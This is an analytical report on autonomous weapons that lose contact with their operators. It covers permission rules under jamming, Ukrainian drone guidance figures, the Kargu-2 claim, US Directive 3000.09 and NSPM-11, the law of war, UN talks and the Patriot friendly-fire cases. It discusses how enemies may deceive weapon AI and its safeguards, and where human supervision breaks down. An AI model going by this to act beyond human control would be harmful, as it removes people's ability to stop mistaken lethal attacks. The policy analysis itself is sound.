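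He lets the recovery time vary by weapon, because a gun defending against a mass of incoming missiles needs to recover faster than a munition circling near civilians. He reports no trial of the scheme, so nobody has shown how often it would prevent a mistaken attack or block a correct one.

In another Modern War Institute article from 2026, Oktenli argues that a separate mechanism should enforce permissions, because an opponent who can deceive the AI may also be able to deceive safeguards built into it. Before a serious action, this mechanism would hold the machine for a limited time and abort if authorisation did not arrive. The possible outcomes are to act, hold, abort or hand the decision to a person, though a machine out of contact cannot hand over the decision.

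AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, describes a similar system that takes control of an aircraft to keep it from hitting the ground and has saved lives. This is good evidence that a separate safety system can override whoever or whatever is flying. But preventing a crash is a much better-defined problem than deciding whether a vehicle is a legitimate target. A separate safety system can also check only the information it receives, so it may approve the AI's mistake if both receive the same false sensor data.

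Messages that arrive after a link is restored also need checks. *Selective Agentic Recovery for UAV Autonomy with a Persistent Mission Runtime* (2026) describes a drone that normally relies on onboard software but can ask a remote AI for help when it has problems with its mission. The design restricts what the AI's answer can contain, and the drone verifies each answer on board before using it. A weapon could similarly check that a late message from headquarters refers to the current target before accepting it.

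### What a slow recovery gains and costs

Suppose a machine measures the quality of its link once a second on a scale from 0 to 1, and needs at least 0.5 for a certain permission. Under the simplest rule, the machine has the permission whenever its latest reading is at least 0.5. Under a rule that is slower to restore the permission, the machine loses it after one reading below 0.5 and regains it after three readings in a row of at least 0.5.

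| Reading | Link quality | Single threshold | Three good readings to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2 | 0.4 | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| 3 | 0.55 | Allowed | Not allowed |
| 4 | 0.45 | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| 5 | 0.6 | Allowed | Not allowed |
| 6 | 0.6 | Allowed | Not allowed |
| 7 | 0.6 | Allowed | Allowed |

The single threshold changes the permission four times, and the slower rule changes it twice. The slower rule also withholds permission at readings 3, 5 and 6, when the link is good enough. If the machine needed to act at reading 5, it would not be permitted to.

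Under the slower rule, the permission is available only if the last k readings were all good. If readings are independent and each has probability p of being good, the permission is available a fraction pᵏ of the time. Suppose readings are good 95 per cent of the time when conditions are sound, and misleadingly good 20 per cent of the time when they are not.

| Good readings required | Available in sound conditions | Wrongly available in bad conditions | Readings an enemy must jam to block it continuously |
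|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 20% | All of them |
| 3 | 86% | 0.8% | One in three |
| 10 | 60% | About 1 in 10 million | One in ten |

Requiring three readings removes most of the false permissions with a modest loss of availability, but requiring ten makes the machine unavailable 40 per cent of the time even when nothing is wrong.

The last column shows a drawback of slow recovery that Oktenli does not discuss. He argues for slow recovery because short bursts of jamming, which can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming, could otherwise switch a permission on at a moment that suits the enemy. But slow recovery also lets an enemy block the permission by jamming only a third or a tenth of the time, whereas a single threshold would require continuous jamming.

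The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but an enemy who knows the rule can stop jamming for three seconds or send a false signal for as long as the rule requires. A longer wait does little against this. Requiring confirmation from another kind of sensor helps more, because the enemy must then deceive both sensors.

The slower rule also makes the machine harder to predict. At readings 3, 5 and 6, the two rules produce different permissions from the same link quality, because the slower one also depends on earlier readings. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026), which concerns software agents and not weapons, reports that permissions depend on history in a similar scheme. Two identical boats side by side may therefore have different permissions, and a commander who has been out of contact cannot tell from present conditions what either may do. The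 first message over a restored link should include the permission state.

### Jamming to create a safe area

If a weapon stops attacking when its link or sensors deteriorate, an enemy can stay safe from it by jamming continuously. Oktenli raises this objection himself and replies that keeping full permission does not defeat jamming and only "converts uncertainty into permission". He adds that designers can set a minimum of useful functions that a machine keeps in poor conditions, so it may lose permission to attack but still be able to move, watch, follow a target, relay data or go home.

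His argument about uncertainty works well for sensors and navigation. A munition that cannot fix its position or get a clear image of its target is more likely to hit the wrong thing, so restricting it prevents mistakes. The argument is less convincing for the radio link. Jamming the link does not affect the camera, so the weapon's own data about the target may be as good as before, but a person can no longer notice an error, supply newer information or stop the attack.

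Jamming gains the enemy less if the machine keeps its other functions, because it does not crash or leave and can still record where the targets are and where the jamming is coming from. But permission to relay data is of little use if the same jamming blocks the relay. Suppose a drone finds a vehicle 6 kilometres inside a jammed area and flies out at 60 kilometres an hour to report it, as Corbett's drones would. The report arrives six minutes late, and a vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be 3 kilometres away by then. That may be soon enough to attack a fixed radar but not a mobile missile launcher. If no other weapon is in range, the enemy keeps its safe area for as long as the jammer survives.

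If a weapon's permission to attack ends when it loses contact, the enemy can protect an area by jamming the link. Jamming already gives the enemy this protection against most drones in Ukraine, which are remotely piloted and cannot carry out an attack without a link. Ending the permission prevents more attacks only in comparison with a weapon that would have attacked by itself, and a person would have stopped some of those attacks.

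Oktenli would also let a weapon that has lost contact keep attacking some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, but would require fresh outside confirmation for others. If the weapon can attack without confirmation, the enemy cannot protect a target by jamming the link, but nobody can call off a mistaken attack. Requiring confirmation lets a person prevent the attack, but also lets the enemy protect the target by jamming. No recovery rule avoids this trade-off. A commander might reasonably accept the risk of error against a jammer transmitting from an empty stretch of sea, but require confirmation for a truck in a town, even though jamming could then protect it.

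## Weapons that attack after the link is lost, and the rules on them

For decades, armies have used weapons that attack without a communications link. A soldier who fires a Javelin anti-tank missile cannot call it back, but this causes little controversy because the soldier has chosen the tank. A munition that searches a valley for an hour and selects a tank itself cannot be recalled either, but its operator has decided much less. It therefore helps to compare such weapons by what a person decided before contact ended.

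### What a person has fixed beforehand

| What the person has fixed | Example | What the weapon settles by itself |
|---|---|---|
| One particular target | An anti-tank missile; a drone whose pilot marks a vehicle before jamming cuts the video | How to reach the target |
| A particular group of targets | A missile fired at a convoy or a group of warships | Which member of the group to hit |
| A kind of object, in an area, for a time | A loitering munition that searches for radars | Whether to attack, when, and which object |

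A Javelin gunner locks the missile's infrared seeker onto a tank before firing. The flight takes seconds, so little can change before the missile arrives. A drone pilot can lock onto a target later, when the drone is already close to it.

Anti-ship missiles are harder to classify. A crew may fire one at the reported position of a ship beyond the horizon, and the missile switches on its own seeker when it gets near. By then the ship may have moved, or another may be closer. In the Falklands War of 1982, two Argentine Exocet missiles fired at a British naval group hit the container ship Atlantic Conveyor, killing twelve people. Decoys had probably drawn the missiles away from a warship. US policy counts such a missile as semi-autonomous if its users' tactics make it likely that the seeker will find only targets an operator has selected. The same missile could therefore fall outside that category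 if a crew fired it carelessly into a busy strait.

Israel's Harpy, which has been on sale since the 1990s, belongs in the last row. It circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives at a transmitter. Its operators choose the area and the kind of signal, but they may not know whether any radar is there. Air-defence radars are a fairly safe category to delegate, and much safer than trucks would be, since few civilian objects transmit in the same way.

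A weapon's software settings can also move it from one row to another. Suppose a pilot marks a truck, the video link fails, and the truck drives behind a barn. If the drone abandons the attack when it loses sight of the truck, it is still carrying out the pilot's choice, but if it searches for the nearest vehicle of similar shape, it has started selecting its own target. A witness on the ground could not tell the difference.

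### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Terminal guidance steers a weapon over the last part of its flight. On a first-person-view drone, the pilot flies towards the target by video and marks it on the screen, and the software then keeps the drone on course. The link often fails at this stage even without jamming, because hills, trees and buildings block the radio signal as the drone descends.

Two public accounts compare drones with and without this help. Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology incubator, gave figures to Reuters in October 2024, and Kateryna Bondar of CSIS published another set in March 2025. Two more describe ordinary piloted drones. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, reported in February 2025 on their research in Ukraine. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served with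 a drone team there, published his team's results in June 2025.

| Who gave the figure | Success without terminal guidance | Success with it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makarchuk | 30–50%; as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% | An official's estimate and, for the second figure, a prediction |
| Bondar | 10–20% | 70–80% | Rounded ranges, with no published count of flights |
| Watling and Reynolds | 20–40% reach the target | Not given | Field research across different parts of the front |
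| Jajcay | 43%; 20–30% if cancelled missions count as failures | Not given | One team's own record |

Makarchuk and Bondar roughly agree about drones with terminal guidance but disagree much more about drones without it, so the claimed improvement from guidance ranges from less than double to eightfold. Differences in pilots' skill, the weather and the strength of the jamming could all explain the disagreement.

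Success rates also depend on which missions are counted. Jajcay's figure falls by about a third or more once he includes missions his team had to turn down because of weather, technical faults or interference. Terminal guidance raises a similar problem because it can help only a drone that gets close enough for the pilot to mark a target. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and loses 40 on the way. Pilots mark targets with the other 60, and 48 of those hit. The manufacturer could truthfully report a success rate of 80 per cent, even though the unit's commander would have 48 hits from 100 drones.

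Hits are hardest to count when the link fails before impact, because the pilot's screen goes blank and only a second drone overhead can show what happened. Ukrainian units also earn points towards new equipment for strikes they can confirm on video, so they have more reason to document hits than misses. Even a confirmed hit may achieve little. Jajcay wrote that most of his team's flights were against targets that another weapon had already struck.

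A fair trial would give the same pilots drones with the software switched on or off at random, and count every launch. About 100 flights of each kind would usually be enough to detect a rise from 40 to 60 per cent. Ukraine flies far more drones than that every day, so its forces may well have run such a comparison privately, but nobody has published one.

Terminal guidance probably helps a good deal, because it deals with a failure that pilots see constantly. The size of the benefit is uncertain, and the 80 per cent figure is best read as what the technology might achieve in good conditions. All of this evidence concerns drones reaching a target that a person has picked. It does not support letting a drone pick the target, and it weakens the case for doing so, since a force can overcome much of the jamming near a target while leaving the choice to the pilot.

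### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that a weapon has chosen and attacked people by itself comes from Libya. In March 2021, a panel of experts that monitored the arms embargo for the UN Security Council reported that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and remotely engaged forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated from Tripoli the year before. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition with four rotors. According to the panel, these weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

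The panel had not established that an autonomous weapon attacked people, though many news reports that spring treated this as the first known case. Its account of the programming describes what the weapon could do, and its sentence about the retreat also covers ordinary drones and other loitering munitions. The panel did not identify any attack in which a Kargu-2 had no link, or in which its software had picked the target. It reported significant casualties among Haftar's forces but did not attribute any death to a Kargu-2.

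The panel's main task was to find out who had sent weapons to Libya in breach of the embargo. Photographs of wreckage were good evidence that the Kargu-2 had been there, but they could not show which mode it had flown in. To establish the mode, investigators would need the weapon's settings or records, or a reliable account from its operators, so an autonomous attack remains possible but unproven. The manufacturer, STM, later said that the Kargu-2 cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button, but STM had an obvious interest in saying so and had earlier advertised the weapon's autonomous abilities.

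### Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and 2023

The main US policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required semi-autonomous weapons aboard uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not select new targets by themselves "in the event of degraded or lost communications". They could still attack a target or group of targets that an authorised person had already selected. The directive also listed degraded communications among the possible causes of weapon failures, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time.

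The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has no such sentence in the corresponding paragraph. It instead addresses the problem through the way it classifies weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which its makers intend it to work autonomously. A drone meant to start choosing targets when its link fails has such a mode, so senior officials must review it.

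| Question | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| May a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform pick new targets after losing contact? | No | A mode intended for this makes the weapon autonomous, which normally requires senior review |
| What if a weapon cannot complete an attack within the set limits? | It must stop or ask an operator; the limit named is time | It must stop or ask an operator; the limits include time, area and other constraints |
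| Which supervised automatic defences avoid senior review? | Those protecting crewed installations and platforms, and not selecting people as targets | Those protecting crewed sites and platforms, and also uncrewed vehicles and vessels, against materiel targets |
| Does the directive cover unarmed uncrewed platforms? | No | No |

Removing the sentence had a limited practical effect, because even in 2012 officials could approve weapons that choose their own targets through the senior review. But the old sentence covered what a weapon did when communications failed, planned or not, while the newer test depends on what the makers intend. If a drone picks a new target because of a software fault, the 2023 text covers this only through its general requirements for testing and reducing failures.

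The 2023 version is stricter in other respects. A munition with permission to search a particular area for 30 minutes must now stay within both limits. If it cannot, it has to end the attack or obtain an operator's input, and without a link it can only end the attack. Losing the link does not itself trigger this rule, so a munition that is still inside its area with ten minutes left may continue. The rule also depends on what the munition can measure, so a false satellite-navigation signal could lead it outside its area without its software detecting the breach.

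The senior review requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. A different under secretary replaces one of the first two for the second approval. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, operating environment or the expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. This could matter a great deal for drones in a war like Ukraine's, where both sides keep changing their software and jamming. The directive leaves officials to judge which changes are substantial.

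Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy in 2023, told Breaking Defense and other reporters that the changes were relatively minor, and stressed that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed some of the new design and review requirements but objected that waivers were still possible and important terms still ambiguous. Under the 2012 version, the deputy secretary of defense could waive most of the review, but not the legal part, for an urgent military need.

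Because both versions exclude unarmed platforms, neither covers a relay that delivers an attack order but delays its cancellation.

### Supervision without a link

An operator-supervised weapon can select and attack targets by itself, but an operator must be able to stop it. Navies have long used automatic guns this way against incoming missiles. The 2012 directive exempted such defences from senior review when they protected a crewed ship or base, where the operator was usually close by and lives were at stake.

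The 2023 version extends the exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. For crewed platforms, the defence must be against an attack that is time-critical or threatens to overwhelm the defender, but the paragraph on uncrewed vessels does not repeat this condition. That paragraph limits the weapon to materiel targets, meaning objects rather than people, but these can include a speedboat with a crew aboard.

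The case for firing automatically is weaker on an uncrewed ship than on a crewed one, and the need for a supervisor is greater, because a mistaken shot may kill people to save equipment. There are still sensible reasons to let an uncrewed ship defend itself, especially if it carries missiles or protects other ships.

A supervisor can stop an attack only if there is time for a report to arrive, for the supervisor to decide, and for a command to return:

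warning time > report delay + decision time + command delay

Suppose a gun on an uncrewed vessel detects a boat 3 kilometres away, approaching at 40 knots, and will fire when the boat is 1 kilometre away. That leaves about 97 seconds. With a live link, a report might take 2 seconds, the decision 20 and the command another 2, so a supervising officer has plenty of time. If the vessel is hiding and transmits only one short burst every five minutes, the gun may fire before the officer learns that the boat exists, which means nobody is supervising the gun even though the link is working as intended.

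When contact ends altogether, the gun could switch itself off, but that would leave the ship defenceless whenever an enemy jams the link. It could keep firing only at objects moving as fast as a missile, since these are unlikely to have anyone aboard. Or it could carry on as before, but then it would no longer be operator-supervised in any ordinary sense.

The paragraph granting the exemption does not mention lost links. The safer reading is that the exemption lasts only while the operator can intervene, and that any mode for firing without contact needs its own senior review. Because the exemption applies to weapons that the department intends to use under supervision, one could argue that a gun with a remote stop control qualifies even if jamming later disables the control. This argument is weak for a ship built for contested communications, because planners who expect its link to fail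 can hardly claim to intend continuous supervision.

### NSPM-11 and the update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the use of AI across US national security agencies. The memorandum calls for faster adoption and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

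The deadline was 3 September 2026, but no updated text appears to have become public by late November. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the update without publishing it. The 2023 version is the latest public one, so it is unclear what has changed, if anything.

The memorandum gives some indication of what an update should achieve. It defines controllability as being able to watch what a system does and what results, and to correct it when necessary. Nobody can do either with a munition that is out of contact. An update could meet the definition by requiring weapons to stop attacking when their link fails. It could also accept setting limits before launch and inspecting the records afterwards as sufficient control. The second approach would permit many more weapons, and the definition does not clearly rule it out.

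Another clause, which may conflict with that requirement, says the agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which US forces depend, or prevent its use. The clause seems to be aimed mainly at suppliers and software tampering, but read literally, it would also count against a weapon that stops whenever an enemy jams its link. The writers of an update would have to decide which requirement takes priority.

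The timetable was also awkward because the directive was due a month before the standard methods for testing AI, which the memorandum gave intelligence and defence officials 120 days to submit.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the speed of the update in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June. He warned that weaker safeguards or rushed reviews could lead to attacks on US troops, allied forces or civilians in countries that host US bases. Those countries might then restrict access to their bases or airspace. An adversary could therefore have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

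This last point is particularly relevant when communications are contested, because an enemy who can jam a weapon's link and feed its sensors false signals may be able to provoke a mistake while its operators cannot intervene. The letter contains no example of anyone trying this. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the danger, whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the office developing these weapons had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He asked for answers by 26 June.

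Others wanted the update to settle what the directive covers. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. CSIS would go further and extend them to targeting software. Similarly, one of Gallego's questions covers friendly fire caused by an AI system that only recommends targets.

Better-written rules would still need people to apply them. GAO, the congressional auditor, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not follow the department's principles for responsible AI. The office that helps teach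 those principles had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts. The sample is small and includes surveillance and planning tools, and some projects were at an early stage, so these answers do not give a failure rate for autonomous weapons. They suggest that some teams had not settled basic questions about monitoring, even for systems that may stay connected.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

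The directive governs which weapons the Pentagon may develop and field, and a separate targeting doctrine guides how commanders choose what to attack. The Joint Staff approved a new edition of the doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document, which is unclassified but not public, and described it in a June report that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

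A new chapter on the future of targeting says that a human in the loop currently initiates each action. It anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines without proposing any.

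The passages that Bloomberg quotes justify full autonomy on grounds of speed and competition. Neither reason depends on losing the link. Human monitoring would need a working link, so a force that adopted the monitored systems would still have to decide what they should do under jamming.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This could be true of current practice even though the doctrine describes a possible future. But "critical" is open to interpretation, and since 2012 the department's directive has allowed supervised weapons that select and attack targets. Doctrine also does not authorise anyone to build a weapon, so a fully autonomous one would still have to go through the directive's reviews unless an update has changed them.

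### What the law of war requires

Existing law applies to these weapons even though no treaty deals specifically with them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) outlines the main duties of parties to a conflict, who must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is out of proportion to the military advantage, and take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

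These duties fall on people, so a commander has to make the necessary judgements before a weapon loses contact, and they have to remain sound until it attacks. How long that takes makes a large difference. Suppose a commander has checked that a stretch of road is free of civilian vehicles, and that one enters at random every two hours on average. The chance that at least one has entered after t hours is:

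1 − e^(−t / 2)

The chance that a civilian vehicle is on the road is 0.8 per cent for a missile that arrives in one minute, about 4 per cent after five minutes and 39 per cent after an hour. Whether the weapon hits that vehicle also depends on how well its software identifies targets. But the commander's knowledge is much less reliable after an hour, and nobody can update it without a link.

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those responsible for an attack to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A commander who has lost contact with a munition may be unable to do this, even after learning that, for example, a ferry has sailed into the munition's search area. The United States has not ratified the protocol, although it accepts the principles of distinction and proportionality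 as binding.

A weapon is not unlawful merely because its attack cannot be cancelled after the link is lost. A gunner cannot cancel an artillery shell in flight either, and the law requires only feasible precautions. But the shell's flight is short and its aiming point is fixed. A commander who launches a munition that will search for an hour knows beforehand that cancellation may be impossible, and can reduce the risk by choosing a smaller area, a shorter time or a kind of target that civilians do not resemble. Under the duty to take feasible precautions, those choices matter as much as anything the weapon does later.

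The law also requires judgements that are hard to express as weapon settings. Destroying a radar might justify some risk to nearby civilians when an air attack is about to begin, but much less after the attack has been called off. The munition's sensors detect the same radar in both cases. If headquarters cannot send the munition an update when the plan changes, it may attack for a military advantage that no longer exists.

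### The UN talks in November 2026

Countries have discussed new rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

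The parties' review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity.

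About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. In October, 163 countries had voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Such resolutions are not binding, and countries that support an instrument do not necessarily support a treaty. But the vote suggests that the consensus rule is a larger obstacle than lack of interest.

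Before the conference, the expert group had agreed on possible elements of an instrument, but not on its legal status. Even a binding instrument would apply only to countries that joined it. The countries most likely to use these weapons on a large scale could stay out, as the United States, Russia and China have done with the treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people, and to restrict the rest. Since 2021 it has proposed limiting the kinds of target they may attack, and how long, where and on what scale they may operate. A commander could program these limits into a munition before it loses contact. The ICRC would also require people to be able to supervise the weapons, intervene in time and switch them off. If a legal instrument required that people be able to intervene in time throughout an attack, a munition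 searching for targets without a link could not comply, even if it searched a small area for a short time.

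## Errors that nobody is in contact to correct

A munition can obey every limit its commander set and still attack the wrong object. Crews make such mistakes too, but a crew in contact with others may hear about an error in time to limit the damage. When a machine is out of contact, nobody can notice its mistake as it happens, stop it, or warn the other machines that run the same software.

Suppose 20 patrol crews each have a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a certain ferry for a warship. On average one crew gets it wrong, and the other 19 can correct it. If 20 boats with identical software see the same ferry in the same light, they will probably all be right or all be wrong. The average number of mistakes is the same, but the boats make them together, so comparing their results does not reveal the error.

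In *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, the report of a NATO workshop, Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018) expect autonomous software to introduce new classes of errors. One remedy they suggest is to run three implementations and follow the majority. If each is wrong 5 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, the majority is wrong only 0.7 per cent of the time, but three copies of one program with the same input make the same errors, so their majority is still wrong 5 per cent of the time.

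A shared fault can also persist after it has been discovered. In February 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. The congressional auditor's 1992 report, reproduced by The Register (2004), attributed the failure to a software problem in the weapons control computer. A small timing error grew the longer the computer ran, until the radar looked for the missile in the wrong place. Any battery with that software would have developed the same error after running as long. The Army had already written a correction, but it reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

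### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies them. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of its Patriot operators after the shootdowns. According to his *Patriot Wars* (2017), engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little friendly traffic to hit.

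The Army had seen signs of trouble in the 1991 Gulf War. A Department of Defense history describes Patriot batteries reacting to false targets caused by friendly radars, jamming pods and communications equipment. Units switched from automatic to manual firing. But Hawley writes that success against Scuds later made the Army complacent about the automatic mode.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. The crew fired in self-defence and killed the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, shows that few of the crew's checks could have revealed the mistake. One of these checks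 was identification friend or foe (IFF), in which an aircraft automatically answers a coded radio query.

| Possible check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Flight path | It matched the computer's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just Iraq's |
| Encrypted IFF | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado did not answer |
| Unencrypted IFF | The battery had not loaded the codes |
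| Wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| Battalion headquarters | The crew could reach it only by radio through a neighbouring battery |
| Waiting | The Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it |

The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit, so its crew did not know to follow the procedure for a failed transponder. The inquiry counted the missing unencrypted codes as a contributory factor, but those codes might not have helped if the whole transponder had lost power.

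Estimates of how long the Patriot crew had to decide vary widely. The British inquiry put it at about a minute, and FlightGlobal at less than a minute, with up to 50 tracks to monitor. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. Even a minute leaves little time to get an answer through another battery's radio.

The inquiry thought that a better picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. It therefore listed the battery's isolation as a contributory factor, along with the missile criteria, the rules of engagement, the training, the Tornado's faulty IFF and the planning of its route.

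On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the batteries were in contact with each other's headquarters. According to a US Central Command summary reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same error. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile. The agreement made everyone "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered two missiles launched.

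Hawley gives a different account. After the Tornado was lost, commanders had put launchers on standby so they could check again before anything fired. Electromagnetic interference then created a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so readying a launcher made it fire. There was no missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18.

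The accounts differ on whether anyone intended to fire. Central Command's summary is official but does not explain how so many operators mistook an aircraft for a missile. Hawley's version does explain it, but he describes his paper as a mostly personal story. In Central Command's version, units were falsely reassured because their reports agreed, and if one cause produced errors on several radars at once, those reports were not independent evidence. In Hawley's version, the order got through but had an effect the officer did not intend.

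### What the inquiries concluded

Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its procedures and was not negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It also decided against disciplinary action over the F/A-18. Hawley reports that an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because he did not abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the officer had acted as the Army trained him.

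The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, looked at Patriot's performance as a whole. It found that the batteries had engaged all nine Iraqi missiles threatening the areas they defended, almost certainly with success each time. It also identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents, which included a US aircraft firing on a Patriot battery:

- The encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.
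- Air-defence systems did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but not skies full of friendly aircraft.

The board recommended better identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, better sharing of information and more control for operators. In *Resilient tactical communications for air and missile defense in contested environments* (Military Embedded Systems, 2026), an executive at the communications supplier Cubic Defense concludes from the Patriot cases that forces need resilient, integrated links. The Tornado case supports that conclusion, but Central Command's account of the F/A-18 case shows that links can also spread a mistake.

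### How far a crewed battery resembles an uncrewed ship

Both Patriot batteries were crewed, so neither case shows a machine acting alone. But the crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and Hawley argues that an automatic weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. A person next to the weapon is not an independent check if they see only the computer's conclusion.

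An uncrewed ship could also have overly broad target criteria, missing identification codes and no picture of the airspace beyond its own sensors. It would have no crew to become suspicious. Designers could program it to wait when a few more seconds might show whether an approaching object is a missile, but if it is one, it may destroy the ship because of the delay.

The comparison is limited because Patriot classified radar tracks by speed and flight path, while many newer weapons recognise objects in camera images and fail in different ways. The sample is also tiny. Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units were friendly fire, which is consistent with a true rate between about 2 and 52 per cent.

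### Why most alarms can be false

The Patriot figures also show how a rare error can make up a large share of attacks. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the period the Defense Science Board studied, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. Because there were only nine enemy missiles, those two errors were 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements.

The same problem affects a drone searching for targets. Suppose an area contains 10,000 objects, of which 10 are targets. The drone's software raises an alarm for 95 per cent of targets and for 1 per cent of everything else:

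real alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

share of alarms that are real = 9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9) = 8.7%

About 9 in 100 alarms are real, even though the software classifies 99 per cent of the objects correctly. For 90 per cent of its alarms to be real, it could raise a false alarm for no more than about one object in 9,500.

A person checking the alarms remotely could reject many of the false ones. The number depends on what that person can see. The figures below assume that the person approves 95 per cent of real alarms.

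| Who checks the alarms | False alarms approved | Real targets approved | Mistakes approved | Share of approvals that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | All | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| A person with only a small image and the software's label | 50% | 9.0 | 50.0 | 15% |
| A person with good independent evidence | 5% | 9.0 | 5.0 | 64% |

A good check removes 95 per cent of the mistakes, but more than a third of the approved attacks would still be wrong. That may be accurate enough to decide where to send another drone, but not to launch a missile. Sending a 10-kilobyte image for each of the 109 alarms also takes about 15 minutes at 10 kbit/s, and if the person spends 20 seconds on each, the decisions take another 36 minutes.

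A distant headquarters can help correct a drone's errors by providing independent evidence, which a second sensor aboard the drone could also provide. Headquarters is most useful when it has information that no onboard sensor can supply, such as a ferry timetable or the route of a friendly patrol.

A commander can also make false alarms less common by narrowing the search beforehand. If the drone searches an area with only 100 objects, 10 of them targets, 91 per cent of its alarms are real. A munition that searches a known missile site is therefore much safer than one that searches a port, even if both use the same software.

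### How quickly a position goes out of date

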